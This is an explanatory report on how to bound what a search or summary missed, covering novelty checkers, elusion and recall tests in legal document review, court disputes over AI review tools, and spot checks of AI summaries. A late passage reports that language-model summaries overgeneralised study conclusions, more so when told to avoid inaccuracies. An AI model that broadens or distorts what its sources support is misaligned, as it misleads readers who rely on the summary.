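ClaimNov splits a proposal into a few separate claims, finds the most similar claims in earlier papers, and rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A language model then uses these ratings to judge the whole proposal. When the researchers gave that model the nearest abstracts instead of the ratings, it rejected 11.8% of the ideas that were later realised. Separating the claims also helps with work that is partly new. The researchers added one established contribution to each of 100 new ideas, and ClaimNov kept 91 of the ideas, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent.

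ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent on whole proposals disappears once the statistics allow for proposals that share an origin. One language model both wrote the disguises and gave the verdicts, which may have favoured some checks. Most of the weaker checks erred towards calling new work old, as in Zyskind's study. But Zyskind's models mostly judged correctly and wrote misleading answers, while several of these checks returned the wrong verdict. Every check worked from a fixed list, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues could hardly test whether the checks would have found the right papers by themselves.

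### Looking for a paper that refutes the claim

Other novelty checkers do search, looking for a counterexample. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts up to three claimed contributions from a paper and writes several search queries for each. In one example, the searches returned 2,328 results, which filters reduced to 73 papers. A language model then compares each claimed contribution with the full text of up to ten candidates. If it decides that an earlier paper refutes the claim, it must quote matching passages from both papers, and software checks that the passages exist.

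If no retrieved paper refutes the claim, the system reports "cannot refute". Zhang, Tan and colleagues warn readers not to take this as proof of novelty, since the search engine may not index the relevant paper. The system also changes the verdict to "cannot refute" when the model reports a refutation but the software can't verify the quotations. This protects authors from false accusations, but a reader who sees only the label can't tell a suspected overlap from a clear difference.

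*NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) instructs the models that score a paper to treat a missing refutation, or a search with few results, as insufficient evidence of novelty. Few results may mean that the field is empty or that the search was poor, and by Bayes' rule a poor search is only weak evidence of novelty. NoveltyScope searches only the titles and abstracts in a fixed local collection, so it can miss an overlap with earlier work that appears only in a methods section.

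A system can have sound rules about evidence and still rate novelty poorly. Tian and Liang compared the system's ratings with expert-derived novelty grades for 50 papers, ten at each level from 1 to 5. When several models debated each paper, the average error was 1.26 points with Gemini and 1.16 with Qwen3. Giving every paper a 3 would have produced an average error of 1.20.

*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system that drafts papers from a researcher's hypothesis and leaves people to decide whether the work is novel. The system's software can confirm that a literature review exists, but the paper states that it cannot certify novelty.

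Readers can't tell from these cautions how much a search is likely to have missed. Zhang, Tan and colleagues plan to measure this by collecting the earlier papers that human reviewers have cited against authors' novelty claims and counting how many each search engine finds.

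## How can a sample limit what a search may have missed?

Someone who has searched a company's files can read a random sample of the files that the search left out, which is impossible on the open web. If a large sample contains nothing relevant, the search is unlikely to have missed much, and a short calculation gives a likely upper limit on the number of relevant documents it missed.

Lawyers developed this check for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over its relevant documents. A large company may hold millions of documents, so its lawyers often use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software ranks or classifies them so that people need not read them all. The other side then wants to know how many of the unread documents are relevant.

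### Recall and elusion

Suppose that a company has 1,000,000 documents. A search selects 60,000 of them, and lawyers read all 60,000 and judge that 20,000 are relevant. The search has excluded the other 940,000. Every document falls into one of four groups:

| | Found by the search (60,000) | Excluded by the search (940,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 20,000 | Unknown: the missed documents |
| Not relevant | 40,000 | Unknown: the rest of the excluded set |

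Recall and elusion both depend on the number of missed documents:

recall = relevant found / (relevant found + relevant missed)

elusion = relevant missed / all excluded

If the search missed 1,000 relevant documents, its recall is 20,000/21,000, or about 95%, and its elusion is 1,000/940,000, or about 0.1%. Recall compares the missed documents with the relevant ones the search found, while elusion compares them with a large set of mostly irrelevant documents. Precision, the share of found documents that are relevant, is 33% here and does not depend on the missed documents.

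### The elusion test

An elusion test estimates the missing number in the table as follows:

1. The team freezes the search. It settles the search terms or the software's cut-off score, and applies the same rule to all 1,000,000 documents, so that everyone knows which are in the excluded set.
2. It decides how many documents to draw and what level of confidence it wants, here 1,500 documents and 95%.
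3. A computer draws the 1,500 at random from the 940,000 excluded documents.
4. A qualified person reads each one and labels it relevant or not relevant.
5. The team converts the number of relevant documents in the sample into an upper limit on elusion, and multiplies that by 940,000 to get a limit on the number of missed documents.

If none of the 1,500 sampled documents is relevant, the rule of three gives an upper limit on elusion of about 0.2%. The exact formula gives 0.1995%, so the search missed at most about 1,875 relevant documents, with 95% confidence. One relevant document in the sample would raise that limit to about 2,970 documents.

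*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) sets out the mathematics of such tests for any system that filters a collection before closer review by people or software. It gives two versions of the last step. The binomial version is the formula just used, which treats the draws as independent. The hypergeometric version accounts for the computer never drawing the same document twice. It finds the largest number of missed documents that would still leave at least a 5% chance of a result this good. For the clean sample of 1,500, that number is 1,873, only two fewer than the binomial limit, because the sample is such a small part of the excluded set.

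In the paper's example, a search excludes 70,000 of 100,000 sentences, and 300 random draws from the 70,000 contain nothing relevant. At 97.5% confidence, the search missed at most 856 relevant sentences by the binomial version and 853 by the hypergeometric one. One relevant sentence in the sample would raise the hypergeometric limit to 1,287, and two would raise it to 1,668.

If the person who reads the sample recognises only 70% of relevant documents, the limit of 1,875 rises to about 2,680. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that this 70% can be a minimum rather than an exact rate. Wrongly labelling an excluded document as relevant only makes the limit more cautious.

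### Why the found documents can't supply the answer

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method of judging a search only by what it found can work without further assumptions. Such a method would save the expense of the sample, since the lawyers have to read the found documents anyway.

An auditor who has correct labels for all 60,000 found documents, but none for the 940,000 excluded ones, cannot usefully limit how many relevant documents the search missed. Suppose a second lawsuit has the same files, the same search and the same labels on the 60,000, but all 940,000 excluded documents are relevant. The auditor sees the same evidence in both lawsuits, so the same method must give the same limit in both. A method that is right 95% of the time in the second lawsuit must give a limit of 940,000 at least 95% of the time. It must therefore give that limit just as often in the first, where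 it rules nothing out because it equals the total number of excluded documents.

A lawyer who calls the second lawsuit absurd, because the search excluded those documents for looking unlike the relevant ones, is assuming that the search works, which the audit was supposed to test. That belief is often sensible, but it can be badly wrong. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) recounts a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched files about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Their average recall was 20%, but their precision was 79%, so most of what they saw was relevant, which may have reassured them.

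### How many labels it takes

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that, to rule out m or more missed documents among N₀ excluded ones, any valid audit must label at least on the order of N₀/m excluded documents. This limit applies even if the auditor chooses each document based on the earlier ones or studies the found documents for clues.

In the proof, m relevant documents are hidden at random in an excluded set that otherwise has none. An auditor who opens T excluded documents has at most an mT/N₀ chance of finding any of them. An auditor who finds none sees the same thing as if the set had no relevant documents, and so reaches the same verdict.

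With 940,000 excluded documents, 1,000 hidden ones and 500 labels, the chance of a hit is at most 53%. An auditor who always passes a clean set would therefore wrongly pass this one at least 47% of the time. To keep that error to a probability δ, while passing a truly clean set with a probability of at least 1 − β, the auditor must label on average at least

(1 − β − δ) × N₀/m

excluded documents when the set is clean. The table applies this to the 940,000 documents, with δ at 5% and an audit that always passes a clean set. The middle column gives the size of a plain random sample that would do the job if it contained nothing relevant.

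| Missed documents to rule out | Plain random sample | Minimum average for any valid audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | about 2,800 | 893 |
| 100 or more | about 27,700 | 8,930 |
| 10 or more | about 243,000 | 89,300 |
| 1 or more | 893,000 | 893,000 |

At best, a better design could cut the work to about a third, and in the last row it could not reduce it at all. The theorem covers audits that must be valid no matter which documents are relevant. An auditor who assumes that the misses are in one part of the files can label fewer documents, but the result then depends on that assumption.

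### Low elusion with low recall

A clean sample of 1,500 limits elusion to 0.2% however many relevant documents the search found, but the minimum recall it implies depends on that number. With 20,000 relevant documents found and at most 1,875 missed, recall is at least 20,000/21,875, or about 91%. If the lawyers had found only 1,000 relevant documents among their 60,000, the same sample would show only that recall was at least 1,000/2,875, or about 35%.

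| Relevant documents found | Upper limit on elusion | Lowest recall the sample allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.2% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 5% |

These are guaranteed minimums, and the true recall may be much higher. A search that found 1,000 relevant documents may have missed none, but to guarantee 91% recall, the team would have to show that it had missed fewer than about 94, which would take a clean sample of about 29,500 documents.

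Grossman and Cormack make the same point with a review that finds no relevant documents. If 1% of a collection is relevant and the reviewers mark every document as irrelevant, elusion is only 1%, although recall is zero. They complain that lawyers commonly offer a low elusion figure as evidence of a good review.

A quoted margin of error can mislead in a similar way. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that "a margin of error of ±2% at a 95% confidence level" usually means only that somebody drew a random sample of about 2,400. It doesn't mean the team knows the number of missed documents to within 2%. Two per cent of the excluded set here would be 18,800 documents, almost as many as the lawyers found.

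The recall calculation also needs a reliable count of the relevant documents found. The lawyers in the example read all 60,000 found documents, but a team that has not read its found set can sample it too. In the example of the 100,000 sentences, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suppose that 100 of 500 sentences drawn at random from the 30,000 found are relevant. The found set then contains at least 4,983 relevant sentences. With at most 853 relevant sentences missed, recall is at least 85.3%. Each of the two limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the recall figure holds with 95% confidence.

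Mistakes by the people who read the found documents can undermine this figure. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, an executive at an e-discovery company, imagines a collection of 5,000,000 documents. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and have not opened the other 4,000,000. A sample of the unopened documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Samples from the other two groups then suggest that the reviewers were right about only 225,000 of the documents they marked relevant and wrongly rejected another 300,000. That lowers the estimate of recall to 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

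Forrest also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which this happened in a real regulatory case. A sample of the documents that the software had discarded contained nothing relevant, and the software reported 100% recall. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing what had happened to each document, which gave a recall estimate of 64%. An elusion test of a whole review must therefore sample from all the documents left out, including those that a reviewer read and rejected.

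### Fixing the search before the audit

The calculation is valid only if the team fixed the search before anyone saw the labels on the sample. Suppose three of the 1,500 sampled documents are relevant, which puts the limit at about 4,850 missed documents. The team notices that all three mention a project by its code name, adds the name to the search terms and runs the search again. The new search finds those three documents. It still excludes the other 1,497, none of which is relevant, so the formula for a clean sample now gives a limit of about 1,880.

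That limit is worthless, because the team changed the search to catch exactly those three documents. The team could have gotten the same "clean" sample by adding the three file numbers to the search, which would have reduced the number of missed documents by only three. The code name may well have improved the search, but the old sample can't show by how much.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore separate designing a search from certifying it. A team may use labels from one sample to improve the search as often as it likes, but it needs labels from an untouched sample to certify the result. If the search fails, the team can use those labels to redesign it, but the new search needs another fresh sample. This holds even if the team changes the search knowing only that it failed, because that result is itself information from the sample.

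Even with a fresh sample for each test, a team that tests ten inadequate searches, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, find a related bias in reviews that estimate recall after every batch of documents and stop as soon as the estimate reaches the target. On average, the actual recall of such reviews is below the target when they stop.

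A team can compare several searches honestly by listing them in advance and holding each to a stricter standard. Limiting elusion to 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean draws for one search, or 528 per search for ten searches at once.

The team can also avoid the stricter standard when each search on the list finds everything the narrower ones do. It sets the target for missed documents in advance, tests the broadest search first, and works down the list until one fails. It then uses the last search that passed. Broader searches never miss more than narrower ones, so any adequate searches come first on the list. The team can end up with an inadequate search only if the first inadequate one passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

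### One decisive document

A single email can decide a lawsuit. If the search excluded that email, a random sample of 1,500 of the 940,000 excluded documents has a 0.16% chance of including it. As the last row of the table of labels shows, an auditor would have to read 893,000 documents, or 95% of the excluded set, to rule out a single miss with 95% confidence. Reading that many removes most of the benefit of using a search.

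Grossman and Cormack illustrate how little a sample can reveal about something very rare. Doctors diagnose cancer in about 617 Canadians a day. A survey of 2,400 people on one day would probably include none of them, which would give a 95% confidence interval of zero to 57,000 diagnoses. The true number is within that interval, but the upper limit is more than ninety times as high.

The test also counts every relevant document equally. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, an article from a law firm, notes that neither side can tell from the elusion rate whether the missed documents are important enough to justify more searching. Grossman and Cormack suggest that perhaps 70% or more of the relevant documents in a typical case resemble each other and may matter little, while a few unusual ones matter a great deal. They consider a search deficient if it consistently misses the unusual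 ones, whatever its recall.

Roitblat (2020) treats the topics in a collection as separate from the documents that mention them. Since several documents often mention the same topic, a search can miss many documents and still find every topic. This is reassuring for facts that people wrote about repeatedly, but not for an admission that somebody made once, in one email.

For such documents, Grossman and Cormack recommend extra searches of the excluded set for whatever a lawyer can imagine being there. If the decisive email would have come from one of three managers in a particular week, someone can read everything those managers sent that week. If the archive is complete, this shows whether the email is among those messages, but it puts no limit on what may have been missed in files the lawyer did not think to search.

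### Collections without a list

The elusion test needs a list of the excluded documents so that the auditor can count them and sample them at random. Many AI systems search collections that have such a list. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, software picks a few passages from a collection and a language model bases its answer on them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe an auditor who draws random pairs of a question and a passage that the software did not retrieve for it, then labels whether the passage contained evidence needed for the answer. They suggest that recall may be the more useful target, because relevant pairs may be so rare that a limit on elusion means little.

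The open web has no such list. A search engine returns the pages it ranks highest, which are far from a random sample, and some pages are not in its index at all. Nobody can say how many pages an AI agent's searches left out, so there is no N₀ to multiply by. The argument about the found documents still applies, so checking the thirty pages that an agent cites, however carefully, sets no limit on what it missed.

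Even if somebody produced a list of web pages, the web's size would be an obstacle. If the web had ten billion pages and a random sample of 1,500 contained no relevant ones, there could still be up to about 20 million relevant pages.

One alternative is to start with items already known to be relevant and count how many the search finds. OpenNovelty plans to do this with papers that reviewers have cited. If a search found all of 300 papers drawn at random from all the relevant ones, its recall would be at least 99%, with 95% confidence, and the calculation would not require a list of the other papers. But papers that reviewers cite are probably better known than most and so easier for a search engine to find, in which case the test would overstate recall.

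The other option is to narrow the claim to a collection that has a list. For example, "No trial in this register, as it stood on 1 September, tested the drug in infants" covers entries that a checker can download. The checker can then examine a random sample of the entries that the search excluded and estimate how many relevant trials it may have missed.

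## What has legal document review learned about such samples?

In an American lawsuit, the side requesting documents can't search the other side's files, and the side holding them usually wants to hand over as little as necessary. They often argue about whether the search was good enough. In *FOMO*, Roitblat (2020) points out that the federal rules require a reasonable effort, not a perfect one. A judge weighs the cost of more searching against the value of what it would probably find. Because nobody has read the documents that would settle the argument, lawyers argue about samples.

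### A protocol agreed in advance

Sometimes the two sides agree beforehand how to measure a search. *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes one such agreement. Air travellers had accused several airlines of conspiring to restrain trade, and one of the airlines, United, was using software to select documents to give them. United agreed to a minimum estimated recall of 75%, and to aim higher if it could with "a reasonable level of precision". It also agreed to have people review a random sample and report how many relevant documents the software had selected, how many it had missed, and how many irrelevant ones it had selected. The travellers' lawyers could then calculate recall and precision themselves.

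United sent its figures one business day before the deadline. A sample from early in the software's training had suggested 85% recall and 58% precision, but the agreed validation sample gave 97.4% and 16.7%. United later said that it had misreported the earlier figures. Of the 3.5 million documents it had handed over, only about 600,000 were relevant, and the travellers' 70 lawyers could not sort through them in time. The judge extended the deadlines and, in this opinion, imposed no sanction. United had far exceeded the minimum recall, yet Lewis and colleagues cite the case as one in which a court punished a party for missing its target.

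A recall target alone is easy to meet, since a company can hand over every document. The agreement also measured recall only over the documents that United gave to the software, and the two sides had separately negotiated search terms to narrow the files beforehand. If such terms let through 80% of the relevant documents, a recall of 97.4% on the remaining files amounts to 78% overall.

### The number 2,399

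Many lawyers came to treat 2,399 as the right size for a sample. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, trace this "odd fixation" to early reviews that estimated elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. The usual formula for the largest sample needed is

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / (margin of error)²

For a margin of 0.02, n is 2,401, or slightly less when the collection is finite. For a margin of 0.05, n is 385.

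To estimate recall, however, n must count only the relevant documents in the sample. Yang and colleagues note that if 1% of a collection is relevant, a sample needs about 38,500 documents to include 385 relevant ones. A sample of 2,399 would include about 24. If the search had found 80% of those, the margin of error for recall would be about 16 percentage points either way.

The number is also used in a rule for ending a review, the "2399 method", under which a team stops after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant document it has found. A team that has found 20,000 relevant documents would stop after reading 26,399, regardless of the recall it had promised.

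### Samples with nothing relevant

Another common practice is to accept a review only if a random sample of the unread documents contains nothing relevant. If the sample does contain relevant documents, the team uses them to train the software further, continues the review and later draws another sample.

This test can reject a very good search. In the earlier example of a million documents, a search that missed 1,000 relevant documents among the 940,000 it excluded had a recall of 95%. A random sample of 1,500 excluded documents would include at least one of the 1,000 about 80% of the time.

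A mediocre search can also pass the test if the samples are smaller and the team makes several attempts. If the search had missed 5,000 relevant documents, its recall would be 80%, and a sample of 300 would be clean about 20% of the time. A team that tried five times without improving the search would have a 68% chance of getting at least one clean sample.

### Stopping at the first good estimate

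In many reviews, people read the documents in batches, and software learns from their decisions to choose the next batch. The team labels a random sample in advance, and after each batch it checks what share of the sample's relevant documents the review has reached. The team stops reviewing the first time this estimate of recall meets the target.

Lewis and colleagues use a simple case to show that such a team falls short of its target on average. Suppose that all N documents in a collection are relevant and the target is 50% recall. The team has a random sample of n documents, where n is even, and stops when the review reaches the sample document numbered n/2. Its expected recall at that point is

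(1/2) × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N

The expected recall is below one half whenever the sample is smaller than the collection. With a sample of ten and a very large collection, it is 45.5%. Ten documents in random positions divide the review into eleven stretches of equal average length, so the fifth of them comes, on average, 5/11 of the way through.

The average shortfall shrinks as the sample grows, but any one review is still likely to stop too early. With ten sample documents, the team stops too early 62% of the time. With 50 relevant documents in the sample and an 80% target, the team stops when the review reaches the fortieth, which is too early 58% of the time.

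Lewis and colleagues' remedy is to decide before the review how many of the sample's relevant documents it must reach. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, the procedure is as follows:

1. The team draws documents at random from the whole collection and labels them. Suppose that r of them are relevant.
2. It finds the smallest number j for which P(X ≤ j − 1) is at least 0.95. Here X is the number of successes in r independent trials, each with an 80% chance of success.
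3. It reviews the collection in any order it likes and stops when it reaches the jth relevant document from the sample.

If r is 50, then j is 45. The team stops too early only if the review reaches 45 of the 50 before its true recall is 80%. When recall is exactly 80%, the review has an 80% chance of having reached each sample document, so it has reached 40 of them on average. The chance that it has reached 45 or more is 4.8%. The team can check its progress as often as it likes, because the number 45 never changes and the calculation covers the whole review.

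They call this a quantile rule because it estimates the point in the review order by which a given share of the relevant documents has appeared. For a target of 80%, the table compares this rule with stopping at the first good estimate. The last column gives a 95% upper limit on recall when the team stops under the quantile rule.

| Relevant documents in the sample | First good estimate: stop at | Quantile rule: stop at | Upper limit on recall |
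|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 24 | 28 | 98.8% |
| 50 | 40 | 45 | 96.0% |
| 158 | 127 | 135 | 89.8% |
| 457 | 366 | 380 | 86.0% |

With a small sample, the team can meet the guarantee only by going well past the target. This adds a lot of work because the last relevant documents tend to be far apart in the review order. A company that must hand over 80% of its relevant documents also gains nothing by giving its opponent 90%. In tests on news articles, the longest of 100 simulated reviews in one category took 14 times as much work with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30. But for a category about Algeria, where finding each relevant document at random meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones, reviews took the least work with the smallest sample. With 14 relevant documents in the sample, the team must reach all of them before stopping, so a single labelling mistake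 can also keep a review going long after it should have ended.

### The Redgrave dispute

All these calculations assume that someone can tell which documents are relevant. A dispute over generative AI in 2026 showed how much the results depend on who labels the documents.

The Redgrave study compared two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron's analysis for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, describes the relevance test as hard. A document had to show compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. One review used aiR, a generative AI tool from the company Relativity, and took one lawyer 18 hours. The other was a managed review, in which 24 people spent 1,123 hours reading documents that older machine-learning software had chosen.

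An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 relevant. The generative tool had found 64 of these, for a recall of 87.7% (95% confidence interval 77.9% to 94.2%), and the managed review had found 47, for a recall of 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%). The generative tool's precision was lower, at 28.6% against 39.2%.

Cormack and Grossman (2026) reply in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that the two processes did different tasks. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a junior lawyer then agreed it was relevant, while the generative tool's selections counted without a lawyer's check. Using Redgrave's data, they compared the two methods under the same conditions.

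| Who has the final say | Recall of the managed review | Recall of the generative tool |
|---|---|---|
| As Redgrave compared them | 64.4% (junior lawyers) | 87.7% (software) |
| Junior lawyers in both | 64% | 59.5% |
| Software in both | 97.2% | 88% |

These differences are based on few documents. In the middle row, the gap is three or four of the 73, well within sampling error. The 97.2% in the last row also makes the older software look better than it was, because the software selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. A random selection of that size would have had a recall of about 76%. Cormack and Grossman accept that reviewing that many documents would probably cost too much, and they conclude only that the two processes are comparable. They also report that a method they developed themselves, trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, was as effective as the generative tool.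 All of these results come from a single case.

The junior lawyers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the software was also trained on their mistakes. This helps explain why measured recall was 100% in the managed review's own check.

But these decisions were mistakes only if the expert was right. Cormack and Grossman measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents both sides called relevant divided by the number at least one side did. The overlap between the expert and the junior lawyers was 0.322. The junior lawyers had accepted about 120 documents in the sample and the expert 73, which fits 47 documents accepted by both out of 146 accepted by at least one. If the junior lawyers' labels had been the standard, the expert's recall would have been only 39%.

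Such disagreement is common. Cormack and Grossman cite overlaps of 0.158 to 0.350 between professional reviewers in earlier studies, and of 0.602 to 0.806 when one expert judged the same documents at different times. After reading the generative tool's reasoning on documents he had marked irrelevant, Redgrave's expert switched ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron notes that nobody tested whether the tool's reasoning could also change his mind about documents he had marked relevant, or had a second expert check whether it had corrected him or merely persuaded him.

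A recall figure therefore always depends on who labelled the sample. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) reports 89% recall and 85% precision for the same Relativity tool, measured against human reviewers' decisions. The precision is about three times what Redgrave found. The documents also differed, so the labellers can't account for the whole gap, but neither figure measures the tool alone. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around one person's judgement, but it wouldn't show whether someone else would agree.

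### What courts ask for

Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) reported in January that no court had declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents are relevant. That changed on 30 June, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler issued an order in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a California case in which LinkedIn Premium subscribers accused the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn planned to filter its files with keywords and then use the AI tool aiR to discard irrelevant documents. Baker McKenzie's *United States early court approval for AI document review* (2026) reports that the judge found both steps reasonable and proportionate. According to Conventus Law, LinkedIn's quality control included having people check samples from each of the tool's relevance categories.

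According to Epiq's *AI and the Law*, the subscribers asked for more evidence about the search, including elusion estimates, the document error rate and figures on the reviewers. The judge refused to order LinkedIn to provide this evidence. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a party must show a specific deficiency before a court will order the other side to disclose such figures.

This rule saves companies from having to defend every search in detail, but the subscribers see only the documents that LinkedIn hands over, and they can't use those alone to put an upper limit on how many relevant ones are missing. They may still notice a gap, such as a reply to an email that LinkedIn didn't hand over. In the airline case, the travellers' lawyers had validation figures because they had negotiated for them in advance.

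### Do the missed documents contain anything new?

Roitblat argues that lawyers worry too much about missed documents, since the ones they find may already cover every topic.

Roitblat (2020), in *Is there something I'm missing?*, tested this by mixing 1,676 short messages expressing prejudice against minorities with 2,000 others. The prejudiced messages served as the relevant documents, and software sorted them into 100 topics by the words they shared. A separate program, given no information about the topics, then searched for the relevant messages. It found 1,358 of them (81% recall) and missed 318. The found messages covered all 100 topics, so reading the missed ones, which covered 93, would have added no new topic.

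At least 939 of the found messages came from the random set used to train the program, and a large random set is likely to cover most topics. But Roitblat got the same result with a program that chose its training messages by predicted relevance. *FOMO* also reports a test on almost 12 million web pages in 64 categories. Roitblat shuffled the pages 2,000 times, and in 95% of the shuffles the first 18.4% of the pages included every category.

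The experiment's weakness is what it counts as a topic. The rarest topic appeared in 0.24% of the messages, or about four. If a search misses a random fifth of the relevant documents, it has a 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, chance of missing all four, but a 20% chance of missing a fact that appears in only one memo. The experiment could hardly have detected such a loss, because software that forms topics from words shared between messages is unlikely to give a single memo its own topic. Roitblat acknowledges that his topics are fairly broad, roughly like the issue tags that lawyers attach to documents.

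Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, calculates that even at 50% recall, there is less than a 5% chance that the missed documents contain a new topic. He argues that a decisive document can count as its own topic and should be no harder to find than other documents. But the calculation covers only one topic at a time. If the relevant documents contained 50 facts that each appeared only once, a search with 80% recall would miss about ten of them, assuming its misses were random.

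The misses may not be random, either. Roitblat mentions a case in which "chocolates" was a code word for a bribe. He sets such cases aside because he is considering documents that nobody has found, not those that somebody has read without understanding. But software trained on ordinary discussions of payments could easily rank an email about chocolates so low that nobody would read it.

Roitblat also suggests that 20% recall may have been enough in Blair and Maron's experiment, since the lawyers were satisfied. But they were satisfied because they greatly overestimated their recall, and they had not seen the relevant documents that the search missed.

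## How many spot checks does a summary of many sources need?

Ten random checks of a report with 100 claims will probably catch at least one wrong claim if 20 are wrong, but will usually catch none if only one or two are. They also can't show what the report left out. To find omissions, a checker has to draw a separate sample from the sources.

A lawyer who finds a relevant document hands over all of it, but a summary is meant to leave out nearly everything in its sources. An omission from a summary is therefore a fault only if including the missing material would change what a reader concludes.

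### Accurate quotations in a misleading summary

Suppose a clinic interviews 400 patients about its new online booking system and has an AI system summarise the transcripts. A reader could check every quotation in the summary, find them all exact, and still be misled. The summary might quote six patients who like the system when it could as easily have quoted six who don't. It might leave out that patients without smartphones struggled to book, or give them half a sentence after three paragraphs of praise. It might conclude that "patients prefer online booking", when the evidence comes from one clinic in one spring.

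*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured the last of these distortions, overgeneralisation, by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. The study recorded whether the conclusions in each text took any of three broad forms: a statement about a whole category without a quantity (such as "parental warmth is protective"), a result in the present tense, or a recommendation.

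Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of its summaries did. The number rose to 80 with a prompt to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in those that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

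Peters and Chin-Yee compared wordings and did not judge whether a summary's broader claim was justified, so changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as overgeneralising even if the evidence supports it. They also did not measure omission in general, so a summary that never mentioned a drug's side effects could have scored perfectly. All ten models they tested date from early 2025 or before.

### Sampling the report's claims

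To look for unsupported statements, a checker numbers the claims in the finished report, draws some at random and compares each with the sources. If f of 100 claims are faulty, the detection probability for ten checks is

1 − C(100 − f, 10) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The last column of the table gives the number of checks needed to make detection 95% likely.

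| Faulty claims among 100 | Chance that ten checks catch at least one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95 |
| 5 | 42% | 45 |
| 20 | 90% | 13 |

If none of the ten checks finds a fault, the checker can be 95% confident that at most 24 of the 100 claims are faulty. That may be enough for someone who wants the general picture, but not for someone who will act on a particular claim.

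Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how likely it is that a report is entirely free of false claims once it has passed a partial check. In their model, a report of n claims is either entirely correct, with prior probability p, or contains f false claims. A checker examines b claims at random and passes the report if all of them are supported. A faulty report passes with probability

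q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a report which passed is entirely correct is

p / [p + (1 − p)q]

They tested the model by assembling artificial reports from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of claims that people had already labelled as supported or not. For every combination of report length, number of false claims and number of checks, they built 1,000 correct reports and 1,000 faulty ones, and simulated 20 audits of each report. The table shows their results for FEVEROUS with two false claims in each faulty report, five checks and a prior of 50%. The last two columns come from the formula.

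| Claims in the report | Faulty reports that pass | All reports that pass | Passed reports that are entirely correct | Checks needed to raise that to 80% | To 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 61% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 88% | 94% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

If a summary makes 80 claims, five clean checks barely raise the checker's confidence above the initial 50%. The pass rate can climb from 61% to 94% just because reports contain more true claims, which make the false ones less likely to be checked. A manager who saw that increase might wrongly conclude that the reports had improved.

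If accepting a faulty report does four times as much harm as accepting a good one does good, a reader should accept a report only when it is at least 80% likely to be correct. Reaching that threshold for the longer report requires checking half of its claims. Bańka and Chudziak recommend either doing more checks when a report makes more claims or limiting report length.

The simulations were almost certain to agree with the formula, because the simulated checker never made a mistake and the wording of the claims played no part. They amounted to drawing coloured balls from an urn, so they don't show how well people check real AI reports.

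How much a pass loses value as the report grows also depends on the number of false claims staying at two. When a fifth of the claims were false at every length, the share of passed reports that were entirely correct fell only from 82% to 76%. A reader who wants to estimate a report's error rate therefore needs about as many checks for a long report as for a short one, but a reader who needs every claim to be right needs more checks as the report grows.

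The model's 50% prior is probably too optimistic for long reports, which contain more claims that could be false. Suppose instead that each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. After five clean checks, the probability that the remaining claims are all true is 0.98⁵, or 90%, for a report of ten claims, and 0.98⁷⁵, or 22%, for a report of 80.

### Sampling the sources

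Suppose the clinic's summary says that 80% of the 400 patients support the new system. A sample of the transcripts can test that figure:

1. The checker numbers all 400 transcripts, including those that the summary never quotes, and draws 50 at random.
2. Before reading any of them, the checker writes down what counts as support and how to treat a patient with mixed feelings.
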